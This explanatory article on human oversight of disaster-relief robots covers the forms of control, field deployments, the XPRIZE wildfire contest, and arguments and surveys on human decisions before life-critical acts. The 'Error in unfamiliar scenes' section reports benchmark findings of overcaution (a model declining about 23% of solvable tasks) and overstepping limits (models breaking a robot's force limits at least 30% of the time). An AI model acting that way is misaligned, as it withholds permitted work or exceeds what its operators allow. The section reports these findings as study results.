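# Human oversight of autonomous disaster-relief robots

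## Disaster robots and the forms of human control

A disaster robot is a mobile machine that emergency workers send where a person would be in danger or would not fit, such as a collapsed building, a burning warehouse, a flooded street or a nuclear plant after an accident. It carries cameras and other sensors, and sometimes an arm or a water cannon. Its operator usually controls it from a safe distance. Responders want to "start remote and stay remote", according to *Performance of Emergency Response Robots*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Software can now do part of the operator's work, but fire services, engineers and lawyers have not yet settled which parts it should do alone or who is responsible for its errors.

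### The machines

Rescue teams usually send in a drone before a ground robot. *Lessons from robot-assisted disaster response deployments by the German Rescue Robotics Center* (Surmann, Daun and colleagues) describes a typical mission in which the team makes a quick overview flight, plans where to enter, and then inspects the site more closely from the air and the ground. After a fire in an apartment block in Essen in February 2022, the centre's task force flew a drone weighing under a kilogram through five apartments in four and a half minutes. A tracked ground robot that came the next day needed about 45 minutes for one apartment, though its job included building an accurate 3D model.

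Ground robots are slow, but they can carry more than a small drone, and many have an arm that opens doors or shifts obstacles. Some run on tracks, and others walk on four legs, like the one in Smithsonian Magazine's *Robot Dog Surveys Collapsed New York Parking Garage*. Firefighting robots are compact tracked vehicles with a powerful nozzle. Nuclear inspection robots look for damage and measure radiation. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) recounts how military-grade robots did this at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan after the tsunami of March 2011.

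### Four forms of control

Suppose a tracked robot comes to a doorway half blocked by rubble. Under teleoperation, a person steers it through from a distance. Under human approval, the robot works out a route, displays it and waits for a person to approve it. Under human supervision, it sets off on its own while a person watches and can intervene. Under full autonomy, it carries out the whole task with no human input during the mission.

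Approval differs from supervision in that a robot that needs approval stays where it is if the person does nothing, while a supervised robot keeps going. Engineers often call approval "human in the loop" and supervision "human on the loop", but usage varies, and Chiou and colleagues also apply "human in the loop" to plain teleoperation. They study variable autonomy, in which control passes between operator and robot during a mission.

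### One search, step by step

A search of a collapsed building has roughly six steps, and each could in principle be done under any of the four forms of human control. Some of the cells in the table below describe routine practice, and others are hypothetical.

| Step | Teleoperation | Human approval | Human supervision | Robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Pilot takes off by hand | Drone prepares a flight and waits for clearance | Drone takes off at an alarm; pilot can abort | Drone takes off with nobody watching |
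| Navigation | Operator drives | Robot proposes a route | Robot drives; operator can stop it | Robot explores out of contact |
| Detection | Operator studies the video | Software flags a shape and asks | Software logs finds; a person can correct them | Software settles whether a room is empty |
| Assessment | Medic questions the casualty through the robot | Software suggests a priority; medic confirms | Software sets priorities; medic can overrule | Software's ranking stands |
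| Report | Operator describes the scene by radio | Operator releases a map the robot has drawn | Map updates itself; operator can amend it | Findings go straight to crews |
| Physical action | Operator works the arm or nozzle | Robot proposes to move a beam | Robot moves it; operator can halt the arm | Robot moves it unobserved |

Launching a drone can involve more than one person. *Drone First Responder Programs* (2023), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes a teleoperator, often at police headquarters, who flies the drone and points its camera. A licensed pilot in command stands somewhere with a view of the drone, such as a roof, and is responsible for making sure it is safe to launch.

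In the Essen mission, the robot's software could avoid obstacles, follow waypoints and explore by itself, but the crew let it do far less. They left waypoint navigation off because they doubted that the control system would cope with loose ground. They did rely on a live 3D model to judge clearances in narrow passages, but the model depended on a Wi-Fi link that was good enough only about 70% of the time.

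Some drones already carry detection software. One of the German centre's aircraft uses an onboard computer to look for people in colour, thermal and laser data. In the field, though, people have mostly done this work. Ray, Singer and Ahmed (2022) studied a Colorado rescue team's drone flights in *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety* and found that one person was often assigned to watch the video feed. They judged computer vision too unreliable to replace that person, given the odd camera angles and the range of things that might be a clue. They suggested that software point out unusual heat, colours or shapes for the operator to check, which is approval in the sense above. Missing a person at this step can be worse than a crash, because rescuers may leave someone behind in a room they believe is empty.

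A US government trial in August 2025 was fairly typical of how responders use robots to assess victims. Responders sent robots up the stairs of an office building to find role players and talked with them through the robots to judge their condition, according to *Inside look*, from the Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate. The DARPA Triage Challenge, a US defence research contest, tests how much of that judgement software can take over.

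Robots' reports tend to pass through the operator. NIST's *Autonomous Aerial Drones Connecting Public Safety* traces drone data from the operator's control unit to the pilot, then perhaps to the incident commander, and only then to crews in the field, and warns of a bottleneck as drones become more autonomous. Human review along the way can be useful. During the July 2021 floods at Erftstadt in Germany, the rescue robotics team compared software-built elevation models from two successive days and saw that the water had dropped by about 40 centimetres. People, not the software, recognised that without the water's pressure the broken edge of the ground threatened to collapse further, and commanders pulled their personnel back 100 metres.

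Physical action is the step where the operator's control is most visible. In the August 2025 trial, participants used handheld controllers to lift, move and carry objects around a mock chemical spill.

A single mission can combine these forms. In February 2021 the German team had to photograph the inside of a burnt-out Berlin factory contaminated with cyanide. A pilot flew one drone in through a roof opening while a second drone hovered above to show the edges of the hole. The first drone took its panoramas inside autonomously, and then the second pilot guided it back out. The drone was therefore autonomous for the panoramas, but not for the whole mission. The word "autonomous" usually describes a step in a mission and rarely a whole robot, so calling a rescue robot autonomous is not very informative without specifying the step.

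### What fire and rescue services use now

Fire services mostly own machines that a person drives. The Los Angeles Fire Department first used its Thermite RS3 in October 2020, on the day the robot entered service. The compact tracked vehicle can deliver 2,500 gallons of water a minute (about 9,500 litres), and its operator uses a controller with a high-definition video feed (LAFD, 2020) from up to 500 metres away (Route Fifty, 2020). Fire captain Eric Scott, quoted in Route Fifty (2020), said the department wants such a machine when walls or roofs may collapse and there is "no life hazard or person inside who needs rescuing". Someone has therefore already made the hardest decision, by concluding that the building is empty, and the operator only has to decide where to drive and where to point the water.

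The department still uses robots in much this way. In June 2026, flames reached an ammonia line in a cold storage building in Boyle Heights, and commanders ordered crews out (FireRescue1, *LAFD crews battle warehouse fire involving solar panels, ammonia leak*, 2026). Days later, the authorities were fighting flare-ups there with heavy-lift helicopters and a firefighting robot (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Heavy-lift helicopters, firefighting robot aid battle at cold storage facility*, 2026). Richard Diede writes in Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) that the department values the technology most for removing crews from exposures they might not survive. That benefit does not require autonomy, because a teleoperated robot removes the crew just as well.

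Other services are buying similar equipment. Chile's firefighters introduced a tracked, remote-controlled robot in September 2026, according to 24 Horas' *Así funciona el robot que debuta y se suma a Bomberos* (2026). Two months later, Seattle's police gave their arson and bomb squad a four-legged Spot robot. KIRO 7 covered this in *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026).

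The broadest recent look at the market for ground robots comes from the US government's equipment-testing programme for responders. *Assessing Equipment for First Responders* (2026), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), describes how the team surveyed 22 products, asked responders what mattered to them, and scored three systems on 20 criteria in an August 2025 field trial. The trial involved responders from six states and three scenarios: a chemical spill, a rubble pile and an indoor medical emergency. The robots were the tracked PackBot 525 and two legged machines, Spot and Vision 60. Evaluators drove them remotely and, in the medical scenario, also used what the DHS Science and Technology Directorate calls "semi-autonomous functions".

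*PackBot is Top Dog in DHS SAVER Study*, by Teledyne FLIR Defense, lists autonomous functionality among the study's 20 criteria, alongside others such as camera sharpness and radio range. The company makes the PackBot, which won, so its comparisons need some caution. When a PackBot overturned in the rubble, a second one recovered it, whereas people had to walk in and fetch the rival systems. The difference matters because retrieving a stuck robot can expose a person to the danger the robot was meant to spare them.

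Control of aerial robots has begun to shift towards supervision. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *California county deploys autonomous firefighting drones with 500-gallon foam payload* describes a team of five aircraft under a single operator. One person cannot steer five aircraft by hand at once, so the operator must be supervising for much of the flight and remains in charge even though the drones are called "autonomous". Fire crews in Aspen, Colorado, are training to pilot large AI-assisted drones that drop water or retardant. Zander (2026), in *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones*, reports that the effectiveness of these drones has yet to be determined.

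Buyers can compare robots using standard test methods. NIST has developed more than 50, and ASTM International, a standards body, has published over 20 of them as standards. Each tests one task, such as crossing gravel, climbing stairs or keeping a radio link without line of sight, and repeated trials show how reliably a robot performs it. The same tests measure the operator's skill, so a commander at a large disaster can rely on a visiting crew's test certificate. There is no set pass mark, so each department describes its mission as a combination of 10 to 20 tests and decides what score is good enough. Autonomy is one of NIST's test categories, but in September 2025 its list of published standards had no entry in that category. Robots that drive themselves can run the same courses, but none of the listed standards is specifically for measuring how well they choose their own actions.

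### What 114 drone calls showed

Ray and colleagues studied flights by the Boulder Emergency Squad, a non-profit technical rescue team in Colorado that used drones on 114 calls between April 2016 and December 2021. The calls were searches, evidence collection, armed police operations, wildland fires and structure fires. The pilots' reliance on automated flight depended heavily on the job. They often let the drone cover the area by itself when photographing a crime scene or a burnt-out site, but rarely did so in searches and never at wildland fires.

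The drones could automatically search an area in parallel strips, like a lawnmower. The squad found this slow to set up and poorly suited to the terrain, though researchers tend to assume that a search needs this kind of coverage. A missing person is more likely to be sheltering in a ditch than lying in the field beside it, so a pilot wants to spend more time over the ditch. In the mountains, a drone also has to keep changing height with the slope, which the automated modes could not do well.

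Tasks also changed mid-flight. In August 2020, a drone was keeping watch over a lone firefighter at a lightning fire when the crew heard of another strike. They sent the drone to look, and it found a new fire about ten feet square and later guided firefighters to the best way in. An automated plan for the lookout task would no longer have been useful.

In Boulder, a single drone might need a pilot, an observer to keep it in sight, a scribe to log battery levels and a specialist to study the images, with a flight controller coordinating them all, although one person could fill several of these roles. Swarm researchers imagine the opposite ratio, with one person directing many aircraft.

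The squad did use some automation on every call. The drones estimated their remaining flight time, and a return-to-home function took over if the battery ran critically low or the connection failed. Pilots set the return altitude before take-off and sometimes triggered the function when nothing was wrong, to bring a drone back. Ray and colleagues concluded that developers should aim for more software like this, which takes over basic piloting and frees the operator to move and look around, and should worry less about sophisticated autonomy that works "out of the box".

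This record covers one team in one county, flying one manufacturer's drones, and it ends in 2021. The City of Boulder's *Public Safety Information Center* page now describes seven drones that can reach an emergency within minutes, under a centre due to begin centralised operations in summer 2026.

### Why teleoperation has prevailed

Chiou and colleagues argue that disaster robots have remained mostly teleoperated because the sites are unstructured and keep changing, the work calls for human judgement, and the institutions are cautious.

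Difficult sites mainly make navigation harder, and both the Essen and the Boulder crews had this problem. Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous* describes a student-built firefighting robot that could work by itself but had not yet been used in a real fire. The main obstacle was unexpected and uneven terrain. Better software and better legs could gradually remove this reason for human control.

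Judgement matters most at the assessment step. Someone has to decide from incomplete information whether a victim is alive or whether a risky move is worth making, and someone has to talk to trapped people. Making robots better at driving over rubble does not solve these problems.

The example of institutional caution is Fukushima, where operators drove the robots entirely by hand because they did not trust the robots' various autonomous capabilities. Conservatism alone does not explain such caution, since the Essen crew were robotics researchers working with their own group's machine and also left its waypoint navigation off. Some of the caution comes from an accurate view of the software, and some from unfamiliarity. Unfamiliarity can keep a robot out of a mission altogether. At Erftstadt, the ground robot and the larger drone stayed unused because the responders had no experience with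 them, and the mission commander could not tell whether a robot would help or get in the way.

Manual control has its own dangers. Robot operators at the World Trade Center in 2001 were short of sleep and peering through dust, and they made mistakes. At Fukushima, plant workers with brief training drove the robots for hours in protective suits while their radiation alarms went off.

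## The case for robots that act without approval

Some engineers and competition organisers want robots to do parts of an emergency mission without asking anyone first, though few want this for every action. The strongest version of their argument is fairly narrow. It holds that waiting for a person's approval does more harm than it prevents when the emergency is moving fast, the action is simple and the robot has passed hard tests. Supporters point to delays, the shortage of responders, radio failure, and the effect of a human check on the system it is meant to protect.

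### Four arguments

Injuries and fires get worse by the minute, and having to ask for approval delays a robot's response. So a robot that can act well should act at once. In *Help is on the Way*, a January 2026 NASA survey of aircraft for disaster relief, Young, Kallstrom and colleagues describe a "golden hour" after a disaster, when effective action does the most for survival. They think uncrewed aircraft may soon be able to respond within that hour anywhere in the continental United States.

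The deadline is stricter for fires. A drone can put out a fire that has just started but not an established one, according to the *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) from XPRIZE, a non-profit that runs prize competitions. A drone that arrives late may therefore achieve nothing. XPRIZE set up a wildfire competition because detection and the delivery of resources are "often too slow, insufficiently coordinated, and not precise enough", according to its *Finalist Teams Book* (2026).

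Most of this delay, though, comes before there is anything to approve, because someone has to notice the fire and something has to travel to it. The argument therefore supports having robots in place and watching more strongly than it supports letting them act without approval. A person already at the screen may need only seconds to approve or refuse an action, and whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how often the person would catch an error.

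The second argument is that there are too few people. A large disaster produces more tasks than the responders present can do, and every robot that needs a person's attention occupies one of them. Past a certain number, extra robots must either act alone or stand idle. Teams can reach that number quickly, as the Boulder squad's drones show, since each could occupy several people. Young and colleagues sketch a response to a major urban earthquake in which small autonomous aircraft survey the damage and software selects which neighbourhoods responders should go to first. An automated call then goes out to registered volunteer drone operators.

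Even that scenario depends on recruiting more people. A shortage of operators is a good reason to use fewer of them per robot, which supervision already allows because one person can watch several aircraft. It is a reason for full autonomy only when there are too many robots to watch, or when the watching is so long and dull that nobody could do it well.

The third argument is that approval needs a working link, and some of the places where robots are most useful block radio. A robot that must wait for approval will be stuck there. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues describe this problem for underwater vehicles in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*. Water absorbs radio waves, a cable limits how far the vehicle can go, and sound signals arrive late. They conclude that nobody can expect an operator to supervise every decision over such a link.

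Rubble blocks radio less consistently than seawater does. The Essen crew's Wi-Fi was intermittent, which is bad for steering but might be tolerable for approving or rejecting an occasional request. A robot that loses contact can also stop, wait or turn back. The argument is strongest for a robot that is deep inside a structure and has to get itself out, and much weaker for one that has found a casualty and could return to where the radio works to report it.

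The last argument is the most ambitious, because it would apply even with a perfect link and plenty of staff. People adopt autonomy for its speed, accuracy or safety. A useful check requires someone with the expertise and time to assess each important decision, but the system gives up much of its speed if it waits for that assessment. Without a real wait, the person ends up approving decisions without assessing them. Albrecht and colleagues compare such an operator to someone who presses a button every time a light comes on. Pressing the button neither improves the decision nor makes the person meaningfully responsible for the harm. Expertise does not fully prevent this problem, because experts can also give a machine's output more weight than their own judgement.

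Albrecht and colleagues criticize meaningful human control, the requirement that a system respond to human reasons and that its acts be traceable to a person who understands them. They do not conclude that it should be abandoned everywhere, because they regard it as the only solution anyone has developed to the problem of harms for which nobody can be held responsible. Where that problem matters most, as with weapons, they would give up autonomy to keep human control. They see a conflict when a person has a veto over a machine that otherwise decides for itself, but not when a person makes the decision from the start and the software only advises.

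For uses with less at stake, they think that once a system has clearly been shown to be safe, it is hard to say what ethical barrier remains. They quote European Commission guidelines that call for more testing and stricter governance when there is less human oversight. This view replaces approval during the mission with proof of safety beforehand, so it depends on good tests. XPRIZE has run the most prominent one.

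### Ten minutes to find a fire and put it out

XPRIZE launched its $11 million wildfire competition in April 2023. Axios' *Xprize launches $11-million contest to transform how world fights wildfires* (2023) reported that the utility Pacific Gas and Electric and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation contributed $10 million. One track was for detecting fires from space. The other offered a $3.5 million grand prize for machines that would carry out the entire response autonomously, on the ground and in the air.

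In the final, each system had to watch an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for eight hours. The organisers would light a controlled fire somewhere in the area up to three times in that period. The system had ten minutes to detect, locate and put out each fire, which is four times faster than current best practice according to XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation*.

The system also had to leave decoy fires alone. *How to win an XPRIZE*, Mouallem's report from the test site near Nenana, Alaska, describes the decoys as a barbecue or a campfire. Volunteers from the University of Alaska lit them and stood by to put out any fire the machines missed. The decoys test judgement as well as flying, because a drone that attacks the nearest heat would fail. An early design proposal on XPRIZE's community forum used roughly the distinction that matters to a firefighter, with small, stationary decoys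 and a spreading target.

XPRIZE's *Frequently Asked Questions* state that teams could put equipment in the test area beforehand. This is reasonable for wildfires, since a fire service can install sensors in a forest before the dry season. But it made the contest more like using a preinstalled fire-detection system with drones than sending a rescue team to an unfamiliar collapsed building.

XPRIZE's recap describes the task as detection, location and suppression "without human intervention", and the FAQ uses the word "autonomously". Neither document covers whether someone could call a drone back in an emergency. Anduril, a US defence-technology company, had a mission-control tent full of laptops nearby, and staff from the University of Alaska's drone centre managed the airspace. People chose when and where to run the systems, and the software was then to make the individual decisions. The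 European guidelines call this arrangement "human in command". Albrecht and colleagues consider it incompatible with meaningful human control, because no person controls those individual decisions.

The three systems that reached the test divided the work in similar ways:

| Team | First sign of fire | Confirmation | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | A tower and aircraft scan for heat | Software combines the sensor data, and aircraft check the location | The nearest drone drops balls of fire retardant |
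| Dryad Networks | Solar-powered ground sensors pick up gases from smouldering | A drone checks with an infrared camera | A second drone drops water |
| AURA Foresight | Cameras on raised platforms look for smoke | A small drone checks with a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder | Software sends a group of larger drones |

AURA Foresight, a British and Australian team, built its system largely from drones anyone can buy. When a camera detects smoke, the software projects a line from the camera across a digital map of the terrain to estimate where the smoke is coming from. If several cameras detect it, the point where their lines cross gives a more exact location. A small drone flies there to check whether the fire is real or a decoy, and if it is real, the software sends the larger drones. The natural point for human approval is just before the larger drones launch, but in the contest the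 software made that decision.

### What happened in Alaska

The competition started with 29 qualified teams and kept losing teams until the test. XPRIZE chose five finalists in January 2026, but two of them, FireSwarm Solutions and Data Blanket, dropped out before the June final, and AURA Foresight took an open place. Wildfire Quest, a partnership between Californian high school students and drone companies, reached Alaska. The US aviation regulator had not approved its suppressant capsule, so the team improvised with vacuum-sealed bags of water dropped through a trapdoor. It withdrew hours before its turn, and XPRIZE would not tell Mouallem why.

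All three remaining teams passed the detection part, according to EcoPortal's *Durante una prueba, sistemas con drones autónomos vigilaron casi 400 millas cuadradas* (2026). Two teams, which the article does not name, got suppressant to a fire, but none put a fire out completely within ten minutes, so nobody won the grand prize. According to the headline, the systems told real fires from decoys in under ten minutes, but the article gives no times for individual teams.

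"Passed" overstates at least one team's result. Anduril's system failed to detect its first two fires. With less than two hours of its trial left, the judges let the company choose whether to withdraw, demonstrate only the suppression drones, or try once more. It tried once more. If EcoPortal is right that every team detected a fire, Anduril must have done so on this last attempt.

XPRIZE (2026) announced awards of $4.55 million across both tracks on 23 September. Anduril came first and received $1.2 million, plus $1 million for its detection, according to EcoPortal, and Mouallem gives the same total of $2.2 million. Dryad received $800,000 and AURA Foresight $500,000. Attwood (2026), in *Award for Bristol drones that target wildfires with autonomous response*, reports the same $500,000 for the University of Bristol's part in the AURA team. Anduril's system won both first place and the detection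 money despite missing two fires out of three, which suggests that the task was very hard for everyone. The University of Sheffield, another AURA partner, was proud of reaching the final but acknowledged that there is "still a lot to do for autonomous systems".

The results support part of the case. Machines can now watch a large forest, notice a small fire and send a drone to check it, with software making the decisions. But they cannot yet do this dependably, and they could not finish the job in time. There were also far too few fires to provide the kind of proof that Albrecht and colleagues would want in place of human control. With at most three fires per team, even a perfect score would be weak evidence of reliability, since a system that misses half of all fires would still have a one-in-eight chance of finding all three.

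Detection was the half of the task that worked, and nobody needs to approve a camera watching a hillside. It gives human crews an earlier start even if no drone drops anything. The drop is the step a person might want to approve, and no autonomous drop in the contest fully put out a fire within the limit.

### What a wrong drop could harm

A drone that mistakes a campfire for a wildfire carries a heavy load of water towards people. The water would probably only soak them, but a falling container or aircraft could badly injure someone. The water would also be unavailable for the real fire. These risks grow with the size of the aircraft. Zander reports that the crews in Aspen are learning to pilot their large drones, so even an early user of AI-assisted suppression is keeping people at the controls.

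Young and colleagues, who generally favor uncrewed aircraft, doubt that drones could safely share the air over a wildfire with crewed planes and helicopters dropping water. The drones could slow the crewed aircraft down or cause an accident. They also call fighting wildfires with swarms problematic because of the number of drones needed and the airspace they would fill.

XPRIZE chose a remote site for the Alaskan test partly to limit hazards on the ground, and wants to evaluate such systems there before they move to places where houses meet forest. That was sensible, but it leaves the consequences of a wrong drop among houses untested.

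Still, success at the XPRIZE task would not show that a robot could treat injured people, which is much harder than fighting a fire. Everyone agrees that a dangerous fire should be put out, and a thermal camera can usually show whether it has been. If the first drop misses, another drone can try. With an injured person, the robot may not be able to see what is wrong, because internal bleeding does not show up on a camera. A mistake can also do permanent harm, since moving someone with an unstable spinal injury can paralyse them. The person may be frightened, refuse help or be unable to answer, and Young and colleagues list the behaviour of people in distress among the things that will be hard for autonomous systems to model. Treating one casualty first can also mean that another has to wait.

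### What robots can do outside disasters

Robots are improving quickly outside disaster work. Young and colleagues point to large advances in automated warehouses, delivery robots and self-driving taxis.

General-purpose AI models can now control robots. A language model can turn an instruction into a plan and write the code that carries it out. This makes a robot easier to instruct, but does not improve its grip or footing.

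A robot that seldom fails at any single action can still fail often over a whole mission. If it had to perform twenty actions in a row, each with an independent 96% chance of success and no second tries, it would complete them all about 44% of the time. A warehouse robot that drops a box can usually pick it up again, but in a collapsed building one failure can leave a robot stuck or knock something down.

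Success in a warehouse is not evidence that a robot can cope with rubble, smoke or injured people. A warehouse has level floors, good light and boxes of known shape, whereas rubble shifts, smoke blinds ordinary cameras, and a casualty may grab the robot's arm. More training on warehouse work would not necessarily help, because disasters are rare and differ from one another. Young and colleagues make this point with self-driving taxis, which learn from enormous amounts of ordinary driving. The taxis were badly disrupted when a large power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, because such outages had been too rare to learn from. A disaster robot would face unusual conditions on nearly every mission.

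The case against autonomy should not rest on robots' clumsiness, because better hardware and software may well overcome much of it within a few years. The shortage of realistic experience will probably last longer, since nobody can stage enough real disasters to train on.

### Compared with what?

Supporters of autonomy argue that a robot should be compared with the help actually available, which in a disaster is often a person who comes an hour later, or nobody. Critics who object that speed is worthless if the act is wrong are, in their view, comparing the robot with a skilled person who is present, informed and quick. Young and colleagues apply the same reasoning to aircraft. Where crewed aircraft cannot or will not go, the only alternative to a mediocre robot is no help, and they argue that uncrewed aircraft should give priority to those areas.

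Anduril's trial shows that a system's value depends on what it is compared with. A system that finds one fire in three is far worse than an alert lookout in a fire tower, but it is an improvement in a forest that nobody is watching, as long as its false alarms do little harm.

This reply is enough to reject the demand that a robot be as good as the best human responder before anyone uses it. But it works only if a wrong act leaves people no worse off than waiting would have. A drop that misses a wildfire meets that condition because it leaves the fire much as it was, but a robot that pulls out the wrong beam can kill someone who would have survived until a crew arrived.

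The lack of human help also has to come from the emergency itself, not from the decision to buy the robot. If a fire service closes its lookout posts because it has drones, the drones have to be as good as the lookouts were, not just better than leaving the forest unwatched.

The same can happen within a single search. Suppose a crew would have reached a room in two hours, but a robot gets there in ten minutes and wrongly reports it empty. The crew will probably search elsewhere, and the person inside, who would have been helped late, gets no help.

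## The case for a human decision before life-critical acts

A life-critical act is one that can decide whether a person lives. Wrongly reporting a room empty is such an act, and so is ranking one casualty below another. The case for a human decision before these acts is strongest when it allows robots to fly, map and search by themselves. It then requires only that a person decide before anyone abandons a room, moves a casualty or puts one victim ahead of another, and that this person have enough evidence and time to disagree with the robot.

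Supporters often treat three arguments as one. They say that robots misjudge unfamiliar scenes, that choosing whom to help first is a value judgement a person should make, and that rescuers owe victims and their families a human decision-maker. These arguments need to be separated because improving the robots would invalidate only the first.

### Error in unfamiliar scenes

Disaster robots will often meet scenes unlike anything in their training, and they may misjudge those scenes without giving any sign of error. A medic who cannot tell whether a casualty's chest is moving knows she is unsure and looks again.

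Software that reads satellite images can attempt tasks it should decline. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed twelve published benchmarks of AI agents that answer questions from images and maps. One benchmark included tasks that were impossible with the data supplied, so the agents should have declined them. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the solvable tasks but declined only 17% of the impossible ones. The model o4-mini declined 90% of the impossible tasks, but also about 23% of the solvable ones. In another benchmark, retries gave the models more correct answers, but 21% to 30% of the new answers were wrong.

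Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, cite similar evidence about robots from a Google DeepMind test of whether AI models stay within the physical limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use. Every leading model in the test broke those limits at least 30% of the time.

Those models were from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Higher scores would not be enough, though, because across the eight models in the benchmark with impossible tasks, skill at the solvable tasks did not predict how often a model declined the impossible ones. Eight models are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason to test separately whether a robot can recognise the limits of its knowledge.

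This argument would favour delegation if robots became more accurate than people in unfamiliar scenes and as good at recognising their own uncertainty, because the human check would then add errors. The DARPA Triage Challenge has begun to measure how close machines are to that point in assessing casualties.

### Choosing whom to help first

Suppose one crew is free and a robot has found people in two rooms. The first room has two people, each with a 50% chance of surviving without help and a 90% chance if the crew comes now. The second has one person, who will certainly die without help but has a 70% chance with it. Going to the first room saves 0.8 lives on average, and going to the second saves 0.7. The crew should go to the first room if the rule is to save the most lives, but to the second if the rule is to help those at greatest risk first. A better robot would estimate the chances more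 accurately, but that would not settle which rule is right.

This argument therefore holds however accurate the robots become, but it supports less than its proponents often want. Emergency services already settle many such questions beforehand in triage protocols, and a medic who follows one does not weigh lives afresh for each casualty. If people choose the rule openly, a robot that applies it is carrying out a human value judgement. When the rule gives no answer, a person still has to decide, for example if a casualty who can walk refuses to leave a trapped child.

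Steps that look purely technical can also involve value judgements. Brandão and colleagues (2020) imagine a drone that looks for victims and delivers medicine from a base in the city centre, where many students live. Starting near its base, it quickly finds many people, most of them young and likely to survive, while older people elsewhere wait, even though nobody programmed it to favour the young. A medic who approved every triage decision would not correct this, because the flight plan would already have determined which casualties she saw, so someone has to approve the search priorities too.

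### What rescuers owe victims and families

Rojahn, Palu and colleagues (2023), in *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare*, describe a common reaction to military plans for automated triage. Many people want to know that whoever was responsible for a relative's death did their best or feels regret, and a machine's choice can look like cold calculation.

If a medic treats someone else first, the family of the person left waiting can ask her why, and she can explain or apologise. If software made the choice, an investigator might be able to reconstruct the reasons for it and an insurer might pay damages, but nobody would have considered their relative and decided. This complaint differs from the objection that no one can be made to answer for a harm, known as an accountability gap. The law could make a fire chief liable for everything a robot does, but the complaint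 would remain because the chief would not have made the decision.

Greater accuracy can outweigh the complaint, though it does not answer it. If a robot's choices would save nine people out of ten and a medic's would save eight, insisting on the medic means that one more person in ten dies, and that person would probably have preferred the robot. The argument for a human decision is most persuasive where people and robots do about equally well.

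### The 2021 review of ethical concerns

A 2021 scoping review, which maps the published research on a subject, found only six peer-reviewed papers in English on the ethics of rescue robots, five of them published between 2014 and 2020. The reviewers searched five databases, including Scopus and IEEE Xplore, for "ethics" together with "rescue robot" or "disaster robot". A first screening cut the 429 results to 42, and two researchers then checked those independently to select the six. The small number is partly due to the search terms, which could easily miss a paper about humanitarian drones.

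The six papers raised seven concerns: fairness, false expectations, the replacement of workers, privacy, responsibility, safety and trust. Fairness came up most often, in four papers. Privacy and the replacement of workers have little to do with autonomy, because a teleoperated robot also films victims and does work that a firefighter used to do. A robot can injure someone whether it is autonomous or teleoperated.

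Four of the concerns bear more directly on autonomy: fairness, responsibility, trust and false expectations. A robot may be unfair in choosing the order in which it reports victims. When it acts unsupervised, it is unclear who is responsible for what it does, and more so if it learns as it goes. Crews who train together can anticipate one another, but an autonomous robot can surprise even its designers, which makes it harder to trust. People who overrate a robot give it jobs it cannot do and approve its proposals too readily, which makes human approval a weaker safeguard.

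The reviewers found much less on what rescuers owe victims. Harbers and colleagues (2017) came closest, remarking that someone wounded and trapped might be shocked to meet a robot with no person around. The reviewers listed dignity as a subject for later work.

### What the public and responders want

Later surveys show that most people want a human to make these decisions. In March 2021, Rojahn and colleagues asked 203 Americans whether a human professional or a computer should make medical decisions, such as which emergency-room patients to treat first. The respondents strongly preferred a human, even though they thought humans were more likely to make culturally biased decisions.

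*Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU* (Aymerich-Franch and Gómez, 2024) reports a survey of 1,092 people, most of them under 35, about 26 functions of healthcare robots. Triage and refusing people entry to a building were the least popular. On a four-point scale of support, a robot that assists a doctor scored 3.11, and one that does the doctor's job by itself scored 1.78. *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) found strong majorities for human decision-makers in representative samples from six countries, across ten scenarios that mostly involved serious risks.

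However, people can come to prefer a computer program that performs better than a human. *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, by Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, reports this result from two experiments, with 181 and 378 participants. Participants saw humans as better at thinking and feeling, and programs as less prone to bias and error. The paper also cites contrary work by Longoni, whose participants kept preferring a physician even when told that the program did as well or better. They suspected that the program would overlook what was unusual about their own case.

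A smaller survey goes further against the argument from respect. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, 69.2% of 172 British laypeople found AI allocation acceptable. They valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency above empathy, though they worried about the "dehumanisation of healthcare".

Some people want a human to decide only because they worry about error, and a good enough machine would satisfy them. Others want a human decision for different reasons. These preferences don't establish what rescuers owe anyone, and they concern settings very different from a disaster. An emergency room has a doctor present and a transplant committee has time to meet, but a trapped person may have to choose between a robot now and a medic in two hours.

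Responders seem fairly comfortable with robots that inform them. Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025), in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, questioned 22 responders from eight countries, most of whom viewed robots favourably. On average, the responders said that a robot's labels for what it sees, such as a victim, a hazard or a clear path, must be 67.8% accurate to be useful and 74.6% accurate to be trusted. Even at the higher figure, about a quarter of the labels could be wrong. That may be acceptable for a hint that somebody checks, but not for declaring a room empty.

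*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) surveyed 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan. The staff trusted a self-driving ambulance less, and were less willing to ride in it, on emergency runs than on ordinary trips. Ten raised concerns specific to emergency driving, including unpredictable traffic and the need for human judgement. When asked about a crash on an emergency run, 19 held the onboard crew most responsible, although they had been told that the crew would not need to touch the wheel or pedals.

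Interviews from two field trials, reported in *Firefighters’ Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024), suggest that drones may move firefighters towards supervisory decision-making. Richio's study of the US fire service, *Exploring the Integration of AI Decision Support*, lists "Maintain Human Decision Authority" among its themes. The groups studied are small and have a stake in keeping their own authority, but they are also the people who would have to work with the robots.

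### Limits based on physical contact

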